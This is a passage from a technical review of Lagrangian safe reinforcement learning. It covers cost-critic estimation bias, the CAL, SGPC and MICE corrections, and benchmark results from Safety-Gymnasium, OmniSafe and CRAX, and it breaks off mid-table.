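Old data slows the correction. The target needs a cost estimate for a′, the action the current actor would take in s′, but the earlier policies that filled the replay buffer may never have tried that action there. The critic then has to extrapolate, and training pushes the actor toward actions whose extrapolated cost happens to be low.

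The multiplier then makes the policy itself riskier. The table shows three updates of λ with a critic that always underestimates cost by 8, d = 25 and a step size of 0.01.

| Round | True cost | Estimate | Change in λ | Change with a correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 22 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 32 | 24 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 34 | 26 | +0.01 | +0.09 |

The penalty falls in the first two rounds, so the actor takes more risks and the true cost rises until the estimate passes the limit. If the critic's error is constant, the true cost settles at around 33. But a riskier policy also reaches states that the buffer hardly covers, where the critic's errors may be larger, so the true cost can settle further above the limit. If the critic misses 30% of the cost, the true cost settles at about 36.

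λ can also get stuck at zero, as it does with an unconverted limit. This happens if, for example, a policy that ignores safety has a cost of 32 and the critic estimates 24.

### How large the errors are in practice

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the result with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the estimate was far below the measured cost, and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. They report the gap as curves, without a summary number.

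This shows that the two problems occur together, but not that one causes the other. Better evidence comes from the same experiment with the cost estimate deliberately raised, as described below. The estimate then stayed above the measured cost, and constraint satisfaction improved.

Training the critic more on the same data doesn't seem to help. Wu and colleagues tested 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step on Hopper and PointButton2. More updates increased the competing off-policy algorithms' reward but did not improve their constraint satisfaction, possibly because extra updates give the actor more chances to exploit the critic's current errors.

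*Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) reports a more serious case. Its agent, Safe SLAC, applies a version of SAC-Lagrangian to camera images. When the critic's average estimate over replayed states determined λ, the bias stopped the agent from learning safe policies. TD3's techniques for reducing reward overestimation did not solve the problem. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the failure to a combination of limited camera views, off-policy data and cost targets that bootstrap after a single step. They don't publish the failed runs, so the size of the error is unknown.

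### Updating λ from measured cost

Hogewind and colleagues fixed the problem in Safe SLAC by updating λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode, which the algorithm sums and compares with d. The cost critic still trains the actor.

A short calculation shows what this buys. Let C_k be the measured cost at update k and η the step size. Each update gives λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η(C_k − d), because resetting λ to zero can only raise it. Adding up K updates that start from λ = 0 gives:

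average of C_k ≤ d + λ_K / (ηK)

If λ is updated from measured cost with step size η = 0.01 and is 5 after 1,000 updates, the average measured cost over those updates was at most 0.5 above the limit d. So as long as λ stays bounded, the long-run average can't stay above d, however wrong the critic is. If λ is updated from the critic's estimate instead, the same calculation bounds only the average estimate, and the true average can exceed d by the critic's average underestimate.

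The bound covers only the average over training, so it allows the cost to swing widely and gives no guarantee for the last policy. It also depends on λ staying bounded, and a critic that fails to detect some hazard could make λ grow without limit.

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026), the agents train on episodes simulated by a learned model, but λ follows the cost of real episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg considered tightening d by a margin large enough to cover the model's errors. They rejected this because it would require error bounds that cannot be usefully estimated from the training data. Their λ can still adjust too slowly. On one task, it rose quickly enough for the agents to meet a loose limit but not a tight one.

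Roy and colleagues found that measured cost is noisy and slow to collect for an off-policy algorithm. Hogewind and colleagues call their procedure stable when the learning rate of the multiplier λ is low enough, but they also found it sensitive to that rate. On DoggoGoal1, tripling the rate lowered cost significantly but also lowered reward.

A designer can also combine the measured cost with a learned score. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) starts from PPO-Lagrangian, keeps the measured episode cost in the λ update, and adds a weighted learned score minus a reference level. The score comes from a model that compares images with text descriptions of unsafe behavior. It can't replace the measured cost, but it can shift the limit. If the score stays below its reference level, λ settles when the measured cost is somewhat above d.

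### CAL's upper bound on cost

Wu and colleagues keep the critic as the signal for λ and try to make it err on the safe side. Their algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), builds on SAC and trains several cost critics on the same data from different initial weights. It uses four critics on the simulated locomotion tasks and six on Safety Gym. Both the actor and λ then use an upper estimate of the cost:

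Q_UCB = mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation

The upper confidence bound (UCB) adds k standard deviations of the critics' estimates to their mean. The critics should disagree most where data is scarce, so the bound adds the most cost to unfamiliar actions. Suppose four critics estimate 18, 20, 24 and 26, which gives a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. The upper estimate is 23.6 at k = 0.5, 25.2 at k = 1 and 28.3 at k = 2. With a cost limit of d = 25, the multiplier λ still falls at k = 0.5 but rises at the two higher values.

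Disagreement between critics measures uncertainty but does not reveal errors they share. If all four critics underestimate the cost by the same amount, their standard deviation is small and the upper estimate is still too low. They learn from the same buffer with the same actor, so some shared error is likely. Wu and colleagues observed something like this on PointButton2, where the upper estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. They attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn.

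### The quadratic penalty

The second part of CAL steadies the policy near the limit. It adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian objective, a technique known as the augmented Lagrangian method:

Q_R − λ(Q_UCB − d) − (c/2)(Q_UCB − d)²

In this formula c is a fixed coefficient, unrelated to the cost of a step. The effect on the actor is to replace λ with an adjusted weight:

λ̃ = max(0, λ + c(Q_UCB − d))

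Suppose the discounted limit is 2.5, λ is 0.5 and c is 10. If the upper estimate is 2.6, the adjusted weight is 1.5, so the actor responds to the violation at once instead of waiting for λ to rise. If the estimate is 2.48, the weight is 0.3, and at 2.4 it is zero, though λ has hardly changed. The adjustment works like the proportional term in the PID controller that Stooke and colleagues use.

Wu and colleagues expect the two parts to help each other. A steadier policy should collect more data around the same behavior, so the critics' estimates differ less and the upper estimate falls toward the true cost. The policy could then use more of its cost allowance. They prove that if c is large enough, the changes in the policy and in λ shrink near a local optimum. The proof treats training as a continuous process. It also takes the upper estimate as given, so it does not address errors that all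 the critics share.

Their experiments mostly support this account. On two tasks, CAL with k = 0.5 had fewer violations and smaller swings in cost than using the upper bound alone with a much larger k. The critics' standard deviation fell toward zero during training, and the upper estimate approached the measured cost.

The ablations, in which Wu and colleagues changed one setting at a time, show what each part contributes:

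- With k = 0 there were significantly more violations, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the algorithm never reached a policy that met the limit. A larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value held back the reward.
- With c = 0 performance oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and constraint satisfaction. A larger c reduced the oscillation but slowed the improvement in reward.
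- More critics generally meant lower cost, but performance was not very sensitive to their number. The benefit was clearer on the hard task CarButton2 than on Hopper or PointButton2.

CAL still needs some tuning. Wu and colleagues used k = 0.5 on every task except one, but they set c to 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant, and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

In the main comparison, with six training runs per task, CAL beat SAC with a PID multiplier (SAC-PIDLag), WCSAC and CVPO when data was limited. CVPO is an off-policy method that updates its policy differently. CAL also matched the reward of the best on-policy methods, which trained for 5 million steps. It makes 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, more than the default for its competitors, but the test with 1, 10 and 20 updates suggests this doesn't explain its lower cost. SAC-PIDLag already has a proportional term, so CAL's upper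 bound on cost is probably the more important difference between the two.

### A trial in online advertising

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where an automated policy bids on ad slots for advertisers. The aim is to maximize the advertisers' total payments while giving each advertiser at least a target return on its spending. The four-week trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records. The platform updated the policy only once a week, so a policy trained with a wrong multiplier would have stayed in use until the next update.

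The table gives the results for the last two weeks. Payments are normalized to protect business data, and a violation is a missed return target.

| Algorithm | Week 3 payments | Week 3 violations | Week 4 payments | Week 4 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
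| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments and the fewest violations in both weeks. CUP, an on-policy method that first improves the reward and then corrects the policy toward the limit, came second on both measures.

The payment ratios may mean little. WCSAC's ratio for week 3 is exactly 0 although its violation rate is 22.57%, which suggests that the normalization subtracts a baseline. If so, CAL's ratio of 226.37 in week 4, against 58.22 for SAC-PIDLag, does not mean that CAL earned almost four times the revenue. The violation rates are easier to interpret, and CAL still missed about one target in six. The trial also compares complete algorithms, so it can't show how much of the gain came from a better cost estimate.

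### SGPC's correction from measured cost

*SGPC* uses measured cost to correct the critic's estimates. It takes the critic's average estimate over a batch of replayed states, subtracts the average discounted cost of the episodes in the current epoch, and then subtracts this gap from the critic's output. If the critic averages 22 and the measured cost is 30, the gap is −8, and an action with an estimate of 20 counts as 28.

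The method uses this corrected estimate only to search for safer actions. For each replayed state, it compares 16 or 64 candidates, which are the actor's own action and small random changes to it. It picks the candidate that best reduces the estimated violation without moving far from the actor's action, and a second multiplier pulls the actor toward that candidate. This multiplier rises whenever the search finds an improvement and never falls, so the pull is still strong if the policy later drifts back over the limit.

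The correction does not affect λ, which is updated from the uncorrected critic. The λ update also evaluates the safer candidate action instead of the actor's own. Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates caused the bias in the two-action example, and here the choice is among 16, so λ may receive an even lower estimate. The second multiplier presumably compensates, since it keeps pushing toward safety when λ falls.

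The paper describes the correction as a heuristic. A gap can appear even with a perfect critic, because replayed states differ from those the current policy visits.

On PointGoal1 with d = 25, adding SGPC to TD3-Lagrangian reduced the mean cost from 24.1 to 9.6 with almost the same reward (23.3 against 23.5). On Hopper, the cost fell from 72.9 to 0.7, but the reward also fell, from 1,095.7 to 826.9. These results support the method as a whole. The ablations remove parts of the actor's objective, including the pull toward safer actions, but none removes only the correction, so its contribution is unknown.

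### Cost critics in on-policy algorithms

On-policy algorithms avoid old data, but their cost critics can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues compared the cost critics' estimates in CPO and PID Lagrangian with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low in the environments they show.

It is less clear how much this matters. PID Lagrangian normally updates λ from measured cost, so the critic's error affects only the actor. If the critic is too low by b in every state, the one-step error used to compute the cost advantage, c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s), rises by (1 − γ)b for every action, which leaves their order unchanged. At γ = 0.99 and b = 10, the rise is 0.1. A uniform underestimate is therefore nearly harmless to this kind of actor. The damage has to come from errors that differ between states, such as a hazardous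 region that looks as safe as its surroundings. Gao and colleagues argue that this happens, but their curves can't confirm it because they show only a single gap at each point in training.

The cause of the on-policy bias is also uncertain. Besides the minimization argument, Gao and colleagues note that a randomly initialized critic is likely to start below the true value in high-cost regions. Part of the gap could be initial error that training has not yet corrected.

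Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) raises the cost estimate near known hazards. It stores compressed copies of the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states, gives each a similarity of ξ / (distance² + ξ) with ξ = 0.001, and takes the square root of the sum. The extra cost is about 3.2 if all ten are identical to the new state, 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if all ten are at a distance of 1. MICE then normalizes these values.

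A weight on the extra cost rises when the critic's estimate is below the measured discounted cost and falls when the estimate is above it. The weight also shrinks over time, so the critic can converge to the true cost. Gao and colleagues prove this convergence for a finite, tabular problem, but their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

MICE had fewer violations than PID Lagrangian and other methods, with similar or higher returns, and its estimates were much closer to the measured cost. The tests covered eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, six runs per task and 10 million steps. Replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the return, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. This fits the calculation above, since a constant does not distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

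### When the estimate is too high

Overestimating cost has the opposite effect on λ. If the limit is 25 and the critic's estimates are always 10 too high, λ stops changing when the true cost is 15. Policies with a true cost between 15 and 25 meet the limit but are treated as violations, which shrinks the set of policies the algorithm can settle on.

In the earlier two-route example, the best policy at the true limit of 25 takes the short route half the time and earns 7.5. At an effective limit of 15, it can take the short route only 30% of the time and earns 6.5. If the critic's estimate is more than 25 too high, even a policy with no cost appears to break the limit. λ then grows without bound, and the actor learns only to avoid cost.

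Overestimates may also be harder to correct. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action, the actor tends to take it, the robot incurs the cost, and the new data raises the estimate. If the critic overestimates the cost, the actor avoids the action and never collects the data that would lower the estimate. Gao and colleagues note that this avoidance also has an advantage, because the error spreads less through bootstrapping when the policy rarely chooses the overestimated actions. They conclude that the best direction for an error depends on the state, since a high estimate prevents dangerous exploration near a hazard but useful exploration elsewhere.

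Deliberately overestimating cost makes the most sense in offline learning, where the algorithm trains on a fixed dataset and cannot run its current policy to find out that an estimate is too low. This makes the loss of some reward easier to justify. Like CAL, *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) estimates cost as the mean of several critics plus a multiple of their standard deviation, and it acknowledges that this narrows the set of feasible policies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the cost critic so that its average estimate for unsafe actions, and for actions outside the dataset, stays above a chosen threshold.

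Leaving part of the cost limit unused is more clearly wasteful online, where the agent can check its costs, than offline. On CarGoal1, with a limit of 25, SAC-SGPC earned a reward of 31.8 at a mean cost of 13.0, while CVPO earned 34.3 at a cost of 23.5.

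## Benchmark suites since Safety Gym

Benchmark suites since the 2019 Safety Gym study have more tasks and compare the Lagrangian methods with more alternatives. The three with the broadest comparisons keep its cost limit of d = 25. In all three, most constrained algorithms can learn to obey a speed limit, but the results differ sharply on which alternative is best.

P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization) adds a cost penalty to PPO and increases the penalty's coefficient while the policy exceeds the cost limit. FOCOPS (first order constrained optimization in policy space) calculates the best policy that stays close to the current one and meets the cost limit, then trains the network to match it. Both adjust a weight on cost during training, so they closely resemble the Lagrangian methods.

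### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* because the software connecting it to the MuJoCo simulator was not updated after 2021. They kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots and added a racecar and a four-legged robot, Ant. A new navigation task, Circle, rewards a robot for moving along a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area. Six velocity tasks reward MuJoCo's standard moving robots for speed but assign a cost above a speed limit. The suite also has tasks with camera images, robotic hands and several agents, which a later section covers.

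The table counts how often the average cost of each algorithm tested from the SafePO library was within the limit of d = 25 on the 20 navigation tasks at level 1 and the six velocity tasks. PCPO is a variant of CPO that first improves the reward and then moves the policy back toward the limit.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 20) | Median navigation return relative to PPO | Velocity tasks within the limit (of 6) |
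|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.26 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.66 | 4 |
| PPO with PID control | 9 | 0.12 | 6 |
| RCPO | 7 | 0.55 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 0.57 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0.25 | 6 |
| CUP | 11 | 0.25 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0.30 | 5 |

The table reports medians because dividing by PPO's return can produce extreme values. On PointPush1, PPO's return was only 0.82, so RCPO's return of 4.35 becomes 5.30 after normalization and would dominate an average.

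PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 navigation tasks, more than any other algorithm, but on six of them it earned less than a tenth of PPO's return. On DoggoGoal1, for example, it earned 2.00 at a cost of zero, while PPO earned 43.10. Level 2 was harder still. On AntGoal2, PPO-Lagrangian earned 1.01 at a cost of zero, while PPO earned 86.14. These policies meet the limit because the robot barely attempts the task, as with Doggo in 2019.

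TRPO-Lagrangian earned much more reward than PPO-Lagrangian but exceeded the cost limit on 12 of the 20 tasks. Some of these violations were small, with costs of 26.30 on AntCircle1 and 26.90 on CarButton1, but others were much larger, such as a cost of 69.30 on CarCircle1.

Ji and colleagues report that PID control reduces oscillation in PPO-Lagrangian, so cost is far above the limit for less of the training time. In the final navigation scores, PID control met the limit on five fewer tasks than the plain multiplier and had a lower median return, but it met the limit on every velocity task.

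On the velocity tasks, most of the algorithms performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% relative to PPO. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained algorithms stayed within the cost limit, but their table shows four exceptions. The largest is TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, with a cost of 59.85. TRPO-Lagrangian also slightly exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah, and PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded it on Swimmer.

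SafePO was also compared with older code on ten tasks. On PointGoal1, SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian reached 47% of PPO's return with a cost of about 37.5, while OpenAI's 2019 version reached 66% with a cost of about 19. On Humanoid velocity, SafePO's version reached 72% and OpenAI's reached 7%, both within the cost limit.

Their summary score for this comparison divides average reward by average cost, and SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian beats the OpenAI code on it by 0.64 to 0.41. This score suits a constrained problem poorly because it keeps rising as cost falls, even when the constraint is already met. An algorithm that earns half of PPO's return scores 2.0 at a cost of 6.25 and 0.5 at a cost of 25, although both costs are within the limit.

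### OmniSafe's tables

Ji and colleagues' OmniSafe tables cover the same six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks (Goal and Button at levels 1 and 2, each with the Point and Car robots). Training lasted 10 million steps, again with d = 25.

On the navigation tasks, no algorithm in the table below met the limit even half the time.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 8) | Range of average costs |
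|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 13.8 to 55.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 20.4 to 40.0 |
| RCPO | 2 | 22.9 to 45.0 |
| PCPO | 1 | 23.0 to 51.9 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 17.9 to 46.8 |
| CUP | 1 | 19.0 to 173.7 |
| CPO | 0 | 28.8 to 48.9 |
| P3O | 0 | 28.5 to 85.9 |

TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit six times, three of them by less than 2, with costs of 25.10, 26.00 and 26.80. CPO exceeded the limit on every task, which matches its result on Safety Gym in 2019. P3O did worst, since it also exceeded the limit on every task and its returns were only between −2.06 and 1.60, while PPO's were between 17.51 and 33.41.

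Some algorithms outside the table met the limit far more often. PPO-Sauté and TRPO-Sauté add the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. PPO-Sauté stayed within the limit on six of the eight tasks and TRPO-Sauté on seven, but neither earned a reward above 2 on any task. The related algorithm PPO-Simmer met the limit on six tasks, and its rewards were just as low.

These averages are very uncertain. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 47.86 ± 103.27 on CarButton2 and 55.50 ± 89.64 on CarButton1. Cost cannot be negative, so a spread twice the mean implies that a few costs were extremely high. For example, if one episode in ten cost 350 and the others cost 14, the mean would be 47.6 and the standard deviation about 101. TRPO-Lagrangian's costs varied less on the navigation tasks, with spreads between 4.70 and 31.72, but its cost on Humanoid velocity was 59.56 ± 117.37, almost the same average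 overshoot as in SafePO.

PPO-Lagrangian's reward also varied. On Hopper velocity, it earned 961.92 ± 752.87, so some runs or episodes probably earned very little. CPO earned 1713.71 ± 18.26 there and stayed within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's reward varied much less on Humanoid velocity, at 6624.46 ± 25.90.

The OmniSafe and SafePO tables are a useful check on each other because the same research group produced both. On two of the eight navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian meets the cost limit of 25 in one table but exceeds it in the other. Its cost on PointButton1 was 20.80 with OmniSafe and 32.98 with SafePO, and its cost on CarButton1 was 55.50 with OmniSafe and 11.87 with SafePO. Given differences this large, a single average above or below 25 is weak evidence of whether an algorithm reliably meets the limit.

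### Suites for other kinds of task

Some suites test tasks other than moving a robot through a hazardous arena. SafeRL-Kit (2022) applies off-policy constrained algorithms to simulated driving, and SafeOR-Gym (2025) covers operations research problems, such as planning and scheduling in factories and supply chains. Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) tests safe navigation in a 3D physics simulation, while GUARD (2023) offers a wider choice of simulated robots, tasks and constraints.

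The navigation and velocity tasks in these suites share many features, including the robots and a cost that usually counts unsafe steps. A Lagrangian algorithm's rank on them may therefore not carry over to a planning problem, where a constraint might concern stock levels or machine capacity. But the most detailed recent evidence still comes from simulated robots.

### CRAX

Ray and colleagues (2019) used three seeds per task, which is too few to settle small differences between algorithms. Slow simulation is a major reason researchers do not run more. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by running both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor. On the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and CRAX at 340,000 to about a million.

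This speed let them train for 500 million steps per run, 50 times as many as OmniSafe, with ten runs per task. They evaluated each final policy on 128 episodes at d = 25. They report that the whole evaluation took two weeks on one processor and estimate that it would take nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

The suite has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty:

- The Point robot drives to goals, circles a fixed point, or pushes a block.
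- A humanoid runs under a speed limit, or moves forward under a low ceiling.
- A six-legged spider walks while keeping some of its feet off the ground.
- A two-legged walker places its feet between hazards.
- A robot arm reaches for targets while avoiding hazards.

Each level tightens one main setting. The spider must keep two feet off the ground at Level 1, three at Level 2 and four at Level 3. The humanoid's height limit falls from 1.30 to 1.15 to 1.00 meters. Unlike Safety Gym's default cost, the cost in several tasks also depends on how serious the violation is, for example how far a foot reaches into a hazard.

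To check the simulation, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on Ant velocity in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. In both, the agent reached a reward close to 3,000, and its cost oscillated around 25. The navigation tasks in CRAX are deliberately harder than the originals, so scores on them are not comparable with those in the tables above.

### Which algorithms met the limit in CRAX

The comparison includes unconstrained PPO and seven constrained methods. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. CRPO has no multiplier. It takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and otherwise takes a step to reduce cost.

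Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. On each task, the safe algorithm with the highest reward wins. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level.

| Algorithm | Safe results (of 24) | Wins | Largest overshoot above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 | 0.3 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 | 7.5 |
| PPO with PID control | 19 | 1 | 1.5 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 | 4.0 |
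| CRPO | 14 | 3 | 11.3 |
| PPOCost | 12 | 1 | 393.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | 6 | 1 | 455.5 |
| PPO | 3 | 2 | 1219.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the only algorithm to meet the limit on every task at Levels 2 and 3. It exceeded the limit only once, with a cost of 25.3 on Point Circle at Level 1. However, it had the highest reward on only two tasks, both at Level 1. On one of them, Point Goal, it scored 34.3 against 34.0 for PPO with PID control, which is practically a tie.

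The strict threshold makes PID control look worse than it was. At Level 2 it counts as safe on only half of the tasks, but it exceeded the limit on the other four by just 0.2 to 1.5. P3O's overshoots were somewhat larger, up to 4.0, and it exceeded the limit on Point Push and Point Circle at every level.

PPOCost's results again show that one fixed penalty weight does not suit every task. At Level 1, a weight of 1 kept the humanoid's cost on the speed limit task to 1.0, far below the limit, but left the cost on Point Push at 150.8, six times the limit.

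### What the rivals earned

P3O and FOCOPS have the most wins but quite different strengths. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets, for both algorithms and PPO-Lagrangian at Level 2.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 16.7 (7.3) | 64.1 (23.4) | 73.3 (24.6) |
| Point Circle | 64.5 (24.2) | 60.1 (28.3) | 62.2 (25.1) |
| Point Push | 10.9 (24.4) | 14.1 (26.3) | 40.5 (24.6) |
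| Reacher Reach | 66.6 (24.9) | 139.3 (24.7) | 177.5 (24.6) |
| Humanoid Velocity | 1594.2 (13.9) | 1785.6 (18.1) | 119.8 (3.3) |
| Humanoid Height | 1703.3 (5.5) | 2310.9 (4.5) | 1244.1 (6.9) |
| Spider Lift | 4.9 (8.8) | 13.6 (14.5) | 0.1 (1.0) |
| Walker Pathway | 6823.0 (20.0) | 7460.7 (19.2) | 856.3 (6.8) |

P3O earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the eight tasks and stayed within the cost limit on six of those seven. On Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was less than a third of the limit, and its reward was about a quarter of P3O's.

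FOCOPS was the best of the three on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach. It barely learned to move the humanoid, the spider or the walker, except in the height task. Its low cost on the tasks it barely learned counts toward its safety score, but results from failing to learn.

P3O won Spider Lift at Level 3 with a reward of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6, so no algorithm that met the cost limit learned the task. P3O also won Point Goal at Level 3 with a reward of 56.0, but FOCOPS earned 63.6 and lost only because its cost of 26.6 exceeded the limit.

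Unconstrained PPO is also a poor upper bound on reward in CRAX. On Point Goal at Level 2, FOCOPS and P3O both earned more than twice PPO's reward of 30.0. A cost limit cannot raise the best possible reward on a task, so PPO must have learned this one badly at its default settings. Scores relative to PPO, like those from Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, would make these algorithms look better than they are.

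### Safety during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training at Level 1. Their cumulative violation is the average amount by which cost exceeds the limit over the whole run, divided by d:

CumViol = average over training of max(0, cost − d) / d

If a policy has a cost of 50 for the first half of training and 25 for the second half, its cumulative violation is 0.5. A run that never exceeds the limit scores zero. Unlike cumulative violation, the 2019 cost rate also counts unsafe steps within the limit.

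P3O had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, it exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over training, although its final cost was only 19.3. P3O also learned fastest of the four algorithms compared, and its speed seems to come partly from violating the limit more early in training.

PID control, which Stooke and colleagues designed to reduce violations, had fewer of them than the plain multiplier on every task where either method exceeded the limit. The two methods' final scores at Level 1 are often close, so a table of final scores shows little of this difference.

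Some tasks don't test the constraint. At Level 1, unconstrained PPO ended within the limit on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0. On Humanoid Height, PPO earned a reward of 5,230 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793. The constraint shouldn't have reduced the reward much there, because average cost never exceeded the limit during training and λ started at zero, so the penalty should have stayed at zero unless individual runs went over. Part of the gap may therefore be chance.

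### How much seeds and settings matter

Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm 20 times on each Level 1 task to measure how the uncertainty in its final score depends on the number of runs. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank only slowly with more runs.

With ten runs it was still about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, compared with about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle. Three runs can also agree by accident. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, so using only three would have made the results look more certain than they were.

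They also varied the settings of each algorithm one at a time on three Level 1 tasks. Cost hardly changed. PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the cost limit on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one configuration. Reward changed a lot, and ordinary PPO settings affected it more than the multiplier's settings did.

The clearest example is PPO's clipping range. By default, CRAX lets the probability ratio move by 0.3 before clipping, and reducing this to 0.1 improved PPO-Lagrangian on all three tasks. FOCOPS does not use clipping, so its default result serves as the comparison. All figures are rewards after 300 million steps, averaged over three runs.

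| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 | FOCOPS, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 108.7 | 112.9 |

With the smaller clipping range, PPO-Lagrangian overtook FOCOPS on Point Push and roughly matched it on the other two tasks, with costs still under 25. The main comparison used the default range of 0.3, which came from software tuned for unconstrained locomotion. FOCOPS also improved with tuning, reaching a reward of 71.2 on Point Push after 500 million steps when its updates could move further from the current policy. Even so, part of PPO-Lagrangian's low reward in the main comparison probably came from its settings.

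The multiplier's learning rate mattered less. CRAX divides the violation by the episode length before updating λ and uses a learning rate of 3. With a cost limit of 25, an episode of 1,000 steps and a cost of 50 therefore raises λ by 3 × (50 − 25) / 1,000 = 0.075. Multiplying the rate by ten lowered PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push from 32.1 to 23.7 and left its cost near 25. On Reacher Reach, it raised the cost from 24.0 to 28.3.

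Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost adapted to the limit on every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising the limit to 35 increased it.

### Easier starts and camera images

Agents that start directly at Level 3 often struggle to learn anything useful. Tomilin and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to train the agent on Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn for the same total number of steps. This helped on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height but made no difference on Point Goal.

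In the second, they trained unconstrained PPO first and then continued with a constrained algorithm. On Walker Pathway, agents trained this way made better use of the cost limit than agents trained with the constraint from the start, which were too cautious. But on Reacher Reach, every algorithm except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit at the end, so a policy that has learned to ignore hazards can be hard to correct.

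Learning from images was harder for every algorithm. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm, including unconstrained PPO, learned a useful policy from 64 × 64 pixel frames. On the other three, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS all earned less reward and met the limit less reliably than they did with the usual sensor readings.

### SAC-Lagrangian in CRAX

CRAX also compares SAC-Lagrangian with PPO-Lagrangian over the same very large number of steps, which is rare. SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on each of four Level 1 tasks, and neither algorithm was better overall. SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 4,988 on Humanoid Height, against 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, and was slightly ahead on Reacher Reach. PPO-Lagrangian earned more on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, where SAC-Lagrangian's costs of 5.4 and 0.4 were far below the limit.

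SAC ran more slowly than PPO. On Reacher Reach, unconstrained SAC ran at 206,000 steps per second and PPO at 621,000, so a full run took 41 minutes with SAC and 13 with PPO.

The setup removes much of what normally distinguishes off-policy learning. The replay buffer holds only the latest million steps, 0.2% of the run. That is about 488 steps from each of the 2,048 parallel environments, less than half an episode in most tasks. Each stored step still enters about 16 training batches, but the data is never very old. SAC-Lagrangian also updates λ from measured episode cost, which avoids errors from the cost critic. The result is therefore weak evidence about SAC-Lagrangian with a few million steps and a large buffer, where off-policy algorithms should have their main advantage.

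### Patterns across the suites

The table compares the three suites. For Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, it covers navigation only, since most algorithms met the limit on the velocity tasks.

| Suite | Lagrangian variants | Best rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, PID control, RCPO | CUP, within the limit on 11 of 20 tasks | PPO-Lagrangian within the limit on 14 of 20, with low returns; TRPO-Lagrangian had the highest median return but met the limit on only 8 |
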